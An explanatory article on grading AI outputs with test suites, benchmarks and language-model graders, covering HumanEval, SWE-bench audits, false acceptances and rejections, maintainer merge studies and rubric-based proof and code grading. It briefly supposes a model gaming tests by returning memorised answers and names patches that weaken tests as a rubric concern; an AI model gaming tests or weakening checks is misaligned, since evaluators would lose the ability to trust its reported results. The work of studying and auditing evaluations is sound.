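# Grading AI outputs with language models, test suites and benchmarks

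## What tests, benchmarks and graders each measure

Automatic evaluation scores an AI model's outputs, such as replies to questions, proofs or changes to a program, without having a person read every one. A test suite is a set of programs that run an output and return pass or fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The simplest rule compares each output with a stored answer. A grader is a language model that reads an output and assesses it, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria that it marks one by one. Many papers call a grader an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

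Tests, benchmarks and graders overlap. A benchmark can use a test suite or a grader as its scoring rule, and some current ones use both. The three differ in the kind of evidence behind a verdict, as a very small programming task can show.

### One function under three instruments

Problem 58 in HumanEval, a 2021 collection of short Python problems, asks for a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the right result is [2, 3]. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) print a solution written by ChatGPT in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* The function finds the common elements, sorts them, and then converts the sorted list to a set. The conversion removes duplicates, but it can undo the sorting because a Python set does not keep its members in sorted order.

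The function nevertheless passed HumanEval's tests. On [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], for example, it returned [2, 3, 4], because Python stores those small numbers in that order. Liu and colleagues then ran it on a larger set of inputs, including one test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists. The correct result is [1, 6, 8], but Python can order a set of those numbers as [8, 1, 6], so the function failed. Both results were accurate for the inputs tested.

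Comparison with a stored answer works differently. HumanEval includes a reference solution for each task, a program known to be correct, and an evaluator could compare ChatGPT's text with that. An exact comparison would reject any correct function that used a loop where the reference used a set, or merely named its variables differently. A softer comparison such as BLEU, a score that counts overlapping runs of words, invites the opposite error here: ChatGPT's function is one conversion away from a correct one, so it could overlap heavily with a correct reference. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. (A unit test also compares something with a stored answer, but that something is the value the program returns, which is why the wording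 of the program stops mattering.)

Grading against stored answers works better when the answer is a name or a date. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automatic marking of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Exact matching agreed with the human verdicts 26 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains a stored answer, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, but it made too many mistakes to be trusted on a single answer.

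A grader would receive the task description and the code, perhaps with the reference solution, and return a verdict with reasons. It needs no input that exposes the fault, because a careful reader who knows that sets do not preserve sorted order can reject the function by reading the code. But Liu and colleagues remark that the function looks correct at first glance, and a grader that sees the sorting step and reads no further will accept it.

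### SWE-bench's pass rule

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set a testing rule that later coding benchmarks adopted. Its 2,294 tasks come from pull requests to twelve popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review. Jimenez and colleagues kept only merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They separated the tests from the rest of the change and ran them before and after applying the human fix. Tests that went from failing to passing are "fail-to-pass" tests, which check whether the issue is resolved. Tests that passed both times are "pass-to-pass" tests, which check whether a fix breaks anything it should leave unchanged.

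The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a proposed change to the code. The evaluation program adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test still passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. The model's overall score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

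The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Because every test must pass, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 old behaviours gets the same score as an empty patch. In a typical task, the evidence that the model solved the new problem comes from a single test. The mean is 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, but a few tasks with enormous suites pull it up. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) adds that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human change touched, so a patch can pass and still introduce bugs elsewhere. Requiring every test to pass doesn't ensure that the tests are the right ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported both overly strict and overly weak tests in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

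### Errors in both directions

Any instrument that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad, and an instrument sorts them like this:

| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 36 | 15 (false acceptances) |
| **Rejected** | 4 (false rejections) | 45 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 |

A false acceptance is a bad output scored as good, and a false rejection is a good output scored as bad. Papers often call them false positives and false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the instrument accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, here 45 of 60, or 75%.

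The instrument accepts 51 outputs, so the model's reported score is 51% when the true figure is 40%. If a stronger model produces 80 good outputs in 100, the same instrument, at the same two rates, accepts 72 good outputs and 5 bad ones, for a score of 77%. It overstates the weak model's score, understates the strong one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 26. A single accuracy figure would not show this, so the two rates are kept separate. The errors can also cancel. With ten false acceptances and ten false rejections, the weak model's score would be exactly 40%, even though a fifth of the individual verdicts would be wrong.

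To evaluate a test or grader, someone has to decide which outputs are good without relying on that test or grader. This is easy for trivia, where the three people who marked answers for Thakur and colleagues agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. It is harder for code, because "good" may mean that a program returns the right results or that the project's maintainers would accept it. The same patch can therefore count as good or bad depending on the definition the evaluator chose.

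### Partial understanding and overfitting

People say that a model "partly understands" a problem when its output meets only some of the requirements. ChatGPT's function, for example, finds the common elements and removes duplicates but does not reliably sort them. People also use the phrase when a model reaches a right answer without valid reasoning, like a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. An evaluator can find missed requirements by scoring each requirement separately. When the answer is right but the reasoning is bad, the evaluator has to examine the reasoning to find the fault.

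"Overfitting" also has two meanings. In one sense, an output overfits to tests when it passes them without solving the general task. A crude version of task 58 would recognise the list [5, 3, 2, 8] and return a memorised [2, 3]. ChatGPT's function presumably contained an ordinary bug, but a pass from the test suite doesn't distinguish that from memorised answers. One defence is to use held-out tests, which the evaluator hides from the model while it works and runs afterwards, as SWE-bench does.

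A model overfits to a benchmark when it scores higher on the benchmark's own items than on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty. One cause is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in the training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing puzzles. Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, as high because the projects are public and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. If a model has memorised a correct solution, a test suite and a grader should both accept it. The mistake is to treat the model's score as a measure of how it will do on new problems.

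### From string matching to graders

In 2021, evaluations of code-writing models mostly still matched programs against a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued for running the code instead, on the ground that developers themselves judge code by its tests. HumanEval had 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and Codex, the OpenAI model in the paper, solved 28.8% of them at one attempt per problem. The paper also gave a standard way to estimate *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The evaluator draws n outputs for a task, counts the c that pass, and computes

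pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n; the average over all tasks is the model's score. With ten outputs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The higher figure describes a user who has some way of telling which of two attempts works.

Tests were no help in grading a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used language models to judge replies to such requests. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge can choose the better of two replies, score a single reply, or grade using a reference answer. GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people's choices matched each other's. The paper also found biases in the model judges, including one toward longer replies.

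That figure concerns preference, on which people often differ. People hardly differ on trivia answers, but a year later Thakur and colleagues found that even their best graders agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other. Those graders were 2024 models, and current ones are much stronger. Still, matching human agreement on preference is not evidence that a grader is equally reliable on correctness.

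By late 2026 all of these methods run side by side. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of a widely used index from that independent testing company:

| What does the scoring | Evaluation and weight in the index | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) | Every test must pass |
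| Programs that check the final state of simulated business apps | AutomationBench-AA (5%) | Share of objectives met; zero for breaking any guardrail |
| The benchmark's official grading server | CritPt v2, hard subset (10%) | Average share of correct answers |
| Grader with a stored answer | HLE-Diamond (10%), AA-Omniscience (15%) | Answer must agree with the stored one; AA-Omniscience also counts wrong answers against a model |
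| Grader with a rubric | GDP.pdf (5%) | Every criterion must pass |
| Tests, plus a grader with a rubric | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) | Zero for failing any blocking check, otherwise a weighted score |
| Graders with a rubric, plus graders that compare two submissions | AA-Briefcase (15%) | A combined rating |

Evaluations scored at least partly by a language model make up 60% of the total weight. Even questions with short stored answers are now graded by a language model, which can detect when two differently worded answers agree.

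The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement of November 2026 gives each model two scores on AA-Briefcase. One is the share of rubric criteria met, and the other is an Elo rating, a chess-style score that also reflects head-to-head comparisons of quality. The model with the highest rubric score, 66.1%, has an Elo rating of 1785, while another model that met only 61.2% of the criteria has a rating of 1800.

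### What running and reading can each establish

A test gives direct evidence only about the cases it runs. More tests would have exposed the fault in ChatGPT's function sooner, and they can expose any fault that changes what a program does on some input, but some faults don't change this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a helper function to print every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new helper and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The text on the screen is the same either way, so no test of the printed output can distinguish this patch from the one the maintainers wanted. They objected that if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination. Under the project's rubric, this is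 a reason not to merge the patch.

A grader can consider that requirement, or any other that someone can put into words, but its verdict can be wrong. Many of the graders that Thakur and colleagues studied sometimes failed to accept an answer that matched the reference word for word. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference answer to consult. In one case, the wrong answers it was grading misled it on an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked on its own.

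## Checking what a test suite accepts and rejects

A pass rate does not show how many good patches the tests rejected or how many bad ones they accepted. To find out, someone has to compare each task's requirements with what its tests check, then examine some of the patches that passed and some that failed. OpenAI published such an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. It had recommended the benchmark since February, and the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After the audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

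### Four ways a task can be broken

OpenAI sorted the faults it found into four kinds: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts.

Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI's audit of the older benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user filed an issue reporting that pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that state a value's type. The maintainers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, although the issue never mentions it. A patch that corrects the diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails with an import error before any test of the diagrams runs.

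An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the maintainers' pull request fixed three problems with one function. The benchmark's prompt describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two. The remedy for this task is to complete the prompt, whereas the remedy for the pylint task is to loosen the test, because the patch does everything the user wanted in a different way.

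Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete patches can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes its author's audit of 100 random tasks using Anthropic's model Claude. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, the prompt specifies that people should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass. The author guesses that the benchmark's builders collected every code change that touched a test, including changes where developers had only adapted old tests to a new function signature.

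A misleading prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the prompt for a task from the OpenLibrary project specifies one space, while the hidden test requires two. Sometimes the prompt is right and the tests are wrong. The developers of flipt, another project in SWE-Bench Pro, wrote an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of" and later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. For the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], the operator should return true, but the test requires false.

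Low coverage causes false acceptances, while the other faults mostly cause false rejections. An audit that starts from failed tasks will find overly strict tests but miss weak ones, because the patches that weak tests wrongly accept are among the passes.

### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI first used an automatic filter to check each task's prompt, its tests and models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

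One review of a benchmark relied mostly on agents, which are models that work in many steps using tools such as a command line. The agents could run the tests and search the project's code, which helped them separate a real gap in the prompt from an ambiguity that the project's own conventions resolve. They made several independent passes over each task, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

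In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, so that it would not influence them. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. Their judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task.

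The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), it was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. A model-based filter selected the tasks the engineers saw, and neither review covered the 445 tasks it passed over. If the filter was as lenient about weak tests as the agents were, OpenAI's figure of 30% leaves out an unknown number of tasks that inflate scores.

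### Why 59.4% and 5–10% can both be right

OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified produced a much higher percentage. OpenAI took the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforced one implementation, 18.8% had tests of functions that the prompt never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these faults and partly because models had memorised some of its solutions.

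Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, had estimated the same benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If 35% of all 85 tasks are invalid, the benchmark's error rate is about 6%. If the same share of the tasks that only one or two systems solved is also invalid, the rate rises to 10%.

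Most of the apparent conflict comes from the different denominators. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and broken tasks are more common in such a group. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is still more than 10%, so the two audits do differ somewhat. Brand and Denain's sample was small (14 invalid tasks in 40 is compatible with a true share of about 22% to 50%), and OpenAI had many more reviewers per task, who may have found more problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed".

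The estimate also depends on the threshold for calling a test too strict. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the prompt and tests of every task and decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, they rated 39 tasks (8%) as significantly too strict and 78 as mildly so. In mild cases, the tests accept only one of several valid choices, even if most developers would make that choice. Excluding these cases lowers the Verified estimate from 23% to 8%.

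These model judges did well on tasks with known answers, flagging 89% of those that human auditors had found too strict but only 4% of those known to be fine. However, those were clear cases, and Aggarwal and Hu had no known-fine tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so the 35% figure is less certain.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, good or bad, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. The 61% is therefore an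 upper limit on the share of failed patches that were correct. If all the patches in that 61% were correct, each of the 30 best systems would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks.

### Bad patches that pass

The usual way to look for false acceptances is to add tests and see which previously passing outputs fail. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval in 2023 with a system called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote some inputs for each problem, and a program altered them to make many more. EvalPlus treated the reference solution's output as the right answer. With 80 times as many tests, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT overtook it. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, so a reference solution's output is not always correct.

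Extra tests can also be too strict. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and inspected them by hand. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required something specific to the reference solution. After correcting these tests, they reran 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading systems, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed.

Some of the corrected tests are open to argument. Yu and colleagues' main example is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The reference solution converts the password to a string first. Twenty-five patches that passed the original tests don't, so they fail if someone has configured the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so another engineer could fairly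 call the new test too strict.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out such disputes. An agent lists what the prompt requires, studies a passing patch for possible violations, and writes a test for each one it suspects. The reference solution must pass the test and the patch must fail it. A separate agent then decides, from the prompt alone, whether the test checks something the task required. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one test that met all these conditions.

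The share varied widely by benchmark, from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE supplied well over half of the attempts behind the overall figure, and its developers had written its tests from scratch to avoid this weakness. The figure for Verified is close to an earlier result. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues' 19.8% is much higher, perhaps because they tested older systems, or because they based their tests on the reference solution rather than the prompt.

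On SWE-Bench Pro, Yao and colleagues made two attempts at each task and rejected 219 attempts that had passed the tests. Those 219 come from at least 110 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark, which is well above the 4.1% and 9.4% for low coverage in OpenAI's audit. The comparison is rough, because one missed requirement is enough to reject an attempt but may not be enough for an engineer to call the whole task broken. Still, the gap fits the suspicion that OpenAI's filter missed many weak tests.

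Yao and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work, reusing the tests written for a few attempts on all other attempts at the same task. It rejected 1,863 attempts, but the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of those rejections. They mainly blame underspecified prompts, because a test that exposes a real fault in one patch can reject another that follows a reasonable reading of the task.

Test suites are especially likely to miss security flaws, because ordinary inputs don't expose them. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks. In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only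 harmless inputs.

In 1,030 usable runs, Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 patches that passed the functional checks but left the code vulnerable. In about half of them the agent had left out a necessary protection, and in 31% it had introduced a new flaw. The count can't be used to estimate a rate for current systems, because all seven systems tested used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose later tasks to fill out their catalogue of failures. They also report that models acting as reviewers failed to stop these flaws, but this is partly because any flaw that a reviewer caught and had fixed would not be among the 170.

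### Patches that pass and still would not be merged

The audits so far check whether a patch does what the task requires, but maintainers expect more before they merge one. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason if they decided not to merge it.

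Maintainers disagree with each other, so a refusal does not prove that a patch is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches merged gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

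Maintainers refused patches for three main reasons. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Passing a patch that does not fix the problem is a false acceptance by any definition. If the code works but is badly written, the test result is correct but covers only part of what maintainers judge. An evaluator can put their objections to such code into a rubric for a grader. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the gain was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

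METR does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers also worked in artificial conditions. They judged patches for old issues without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

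The study supports a gap between the pass rate and the adjusted merge rate, but its evidence on whether the gap is growing is weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. Among models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

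METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That rate, about 4%, is well below the 16% from OpenAI's audit, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. The standards also differ. OpenAI's audit counts a rejected patch as wrongly rejected if it is functionally correct, while METR's review also requires it to be good enough to merge.

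METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was the forerunner of this study. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could merge as it stood, including the four that had passed. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, a shortcoming that maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore.

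### A short audit procedure

An evaluator who has the tasks, the tests and some models' outputs can combine these methods on a small scale.

1. Before reading any outputs, write down whether a good one must be fit to merge or only return the right results.
2. Draw one random sample from the passing outputs and another from the failing ones. If 50 passing outputs turn out to contain no bad ones, the true rate could still be about 6%, so a small sample can expose a poor test suite more easily than it can clear a good one.
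3. Run the tests on the original code and on the reference solution. A test that already passes on the original code is no evidence that a patch fixed anything, and if the reference solution fails, the task or its setup is broken.
4. List the prompt's requirements beside the things the tests check. A requirement with no test is a gap in coverage. A check with no matching requirement may be too strict, unless the project's conventions settle the point. A language model can make the first pass, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) prints instructions for doing so with or without records of agents' attempts. Use the attempts if they exist: *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that some faults appear only when a correct output in an unexpected form meets the scoring program.
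5. Confirm each suspicion by running code. For a gap, write the missing test, make sure the reference solution passes it, and run it on the accepted outputs. For a strict test, loosen the one doubtful detail, make sure the original code still fails, and rerun the rejected outputs. Then read the ones that now pass, because some of them will be wrong.
6. Give the disputed cases to people who know the project, and let them decide before they see the model's opinion. Add some outputs already known to be good, to learn how often the reviewers reject those.
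7. Report false acceptances and false rejections separately, each with the number of outputs inspected and how they were chosen. Then repair or remove the faulty tasks and compute the scores again. If the models change places, the original ranking depended on the faults.

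## Building a grader

Many outputs have no usable tests, either because nobody wrote any or because the output is an essay, a proof or a free-form answer. To grade these outputs with a language model, an evaluator has to decide what to give the model besides the output, and what the model should return.

### Matching a response to a stored answer

The simplest grader is given a question, a stored answer and a free response, and checks whether the response means the same as the stored answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with multiple choice and with graders that are not given a stored answer.

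Multiple-choice questions need no grader, but a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%, and 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question.

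They then used several methods to grade one model's answers to hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They compared each method's verdicts with those of a rule-based checker that can tell when two mathematical expressions are equal. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with the checker (Scott's π) |
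|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters), no stored answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the stored answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, with the stored answer | 0.98 |

A very small model with the stored answer grades better than a model about 400 times its size without it, because the small model only has to recognise an equivalent expression rather than work out whether the answer is right.

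Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions with answers in words, from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The better matchers agreed with a human marker about as well as two human markers agreed with each other. The 2024 graders that Thakur and colleagues studied did not reach that level on trivia. Strong models without the stored answer did worse, and over 80% of their errors were accepting a wrong response. The human markers also compared each response with the stored answer, so the result shows that models can make that comparison as well as people can, but not whether the stored answers are correct.

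Switching to free responses changed the ranking of several models. It added little or nothing to the cost, because models write longer responses when they have options to work through. But the method needs questions with a single right answer, and more than half of the original questions had to be removed, mostly because they were too vague without their options. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

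### Reference solutions, marking schemes and surrounding code

A proof has no short answer to match, so the grader needs other help. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 model-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. They then gave six models the same proofs with different supporting material. The table gives the average distance from the expert's mark, in points, for four of the six:

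| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points. The scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of three later steps, and it caps the mark at 3 if the proof stops after the second step. All six models' grading improved more with a marking scheme than with a reference solution. With both, o3 improved further, but the other five did slightly worse than with the scheme alone.

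Without supporting material, graders scored proofs too high, especially bad ones. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3's scores were 1.7 points too high on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without a reference can't determine how far a failed proof got. A reference solution shows a complete proof, and a marking scheme also gives the points for each part.

The experts used the same marking schemes as the graders that had them, which raised those graders' agreement with the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'. So part of the improvement comes from applying the same rules as the human markers. An evaluator who wants a grader to reproduce certain people's marks should give it the scheme those people use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts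 considered about 85% of them reasonable.

The wording of the instructions mattered less than the choice of model or the supporting material. The strongest grader, o3, did best when it could give credit for valid alternative approaches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the grading scheme strictly.

A grader that reads only the issue and the patch can't see the functions that the patch calls or the conventions of the project. One remedy is to have an agent read the project first and write down what a good patch must do. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such criteria with and without access to the code. Without access, it wrote criteria like "Modifies the kbd role implementation file", which leaves the grader to guess which file that is. With access,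 it named the class and the file. A grader then used the criteria to choose one of 16 patches for each task. When the criteria were written without access to the code, the share of chosen patches that passed the tests was 4.0 percentage points lower for one patch-writing model and 1.4 points lower for another.

It is less clear whether a grader should also read the model's account of its own work. The benchmark *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that graders did better on average when they saw a model's full response than when they saw only its code. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's working record from the grader, citing earlier evidence that an agent's reasoning can unduly sway a grader. These could both be right, because a full response and a working record differ a lot in length and content. An evaluator who has outputs of known quality can test the grader with and without the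 model's account.

### A verdict, a score or a preference

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is enough when an answer has to match a stored one, but it is a poor guide for choosing among several imperfect outputs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different graders to select the best. The proofs selected by a simple correct-or-incorrect grader received an average of 2.48 out of 7 from experts. Those selected by ProofGrader, their best design, which gives marks from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14. Always selecting the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Some of the difference between the two graders may arise because ProofGrader also reads the reference solution and the marking scheme and takes the median of five runs. The repeated runs probably explain little of it, since they reduced the average error only from 0.98 to 0.93 in the main experiment.

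Finer scales don't always give finer judgments. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of replies to the same prompts, 59.8% of the pairs tied when GPT-5 scored each reply separately, so the choice between those replies was random. Only 3.9% tied when GPT-5 compared the two replies directly.

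Landesberg also found that selecting replies by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement over random picks that perfect selection would bring, while direct comparison achieved 61.2%. The pairs include 500 with one deliberately unhelpful reply, which raises both figures, and the gain was less dependable when the grader had to choose among four replies. *CodeJudgeBench* found the same weakness in separate scoring on code, where about half of the pairs tied and direct comparison was clearly more accurate.

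With proofs, by contrast, Ma and colleagues' scores selected better candidates than tournaments in which o3 compared two proofs at a time. This is probably because a marking scheme gives each score a definite meaning, whereas a grader has no standard for separating a chatbot reply worth 80 from one worth 85. The number of calls needed to compare every pair also grows quickly with the number of outputs. For 16 proofs it takes 120 calls, while ProofGrader's five runs on each proof take 80. A knockout tournament needs only 15, but one mistaken comparison can eliminate the best proof.

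An evaluator can't tell from a preference between two outputs whether the better one is good enough to use, and the order and length of the outputs can influence the preference. An evaluator who needs to know how often a model succeeds therefore needs verdicts or scores. One who only needs to choose between two outputs, and has no marking scheme, will usually do better with a preference.

### Marking each criterion

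A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller ones. In Raghavendra and colleagues' system, an agent first receives the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It searches the code, reads the relevant files, and writes a list of short criteria, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria fall under four headings, which the paper calls axes:

- *File change*: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
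- *Spec alignment*: the patch does what the issue asks.
- *Integrity*: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or make other unrelated changes.
- *Runtime*: the code should behave as intended when it runs.

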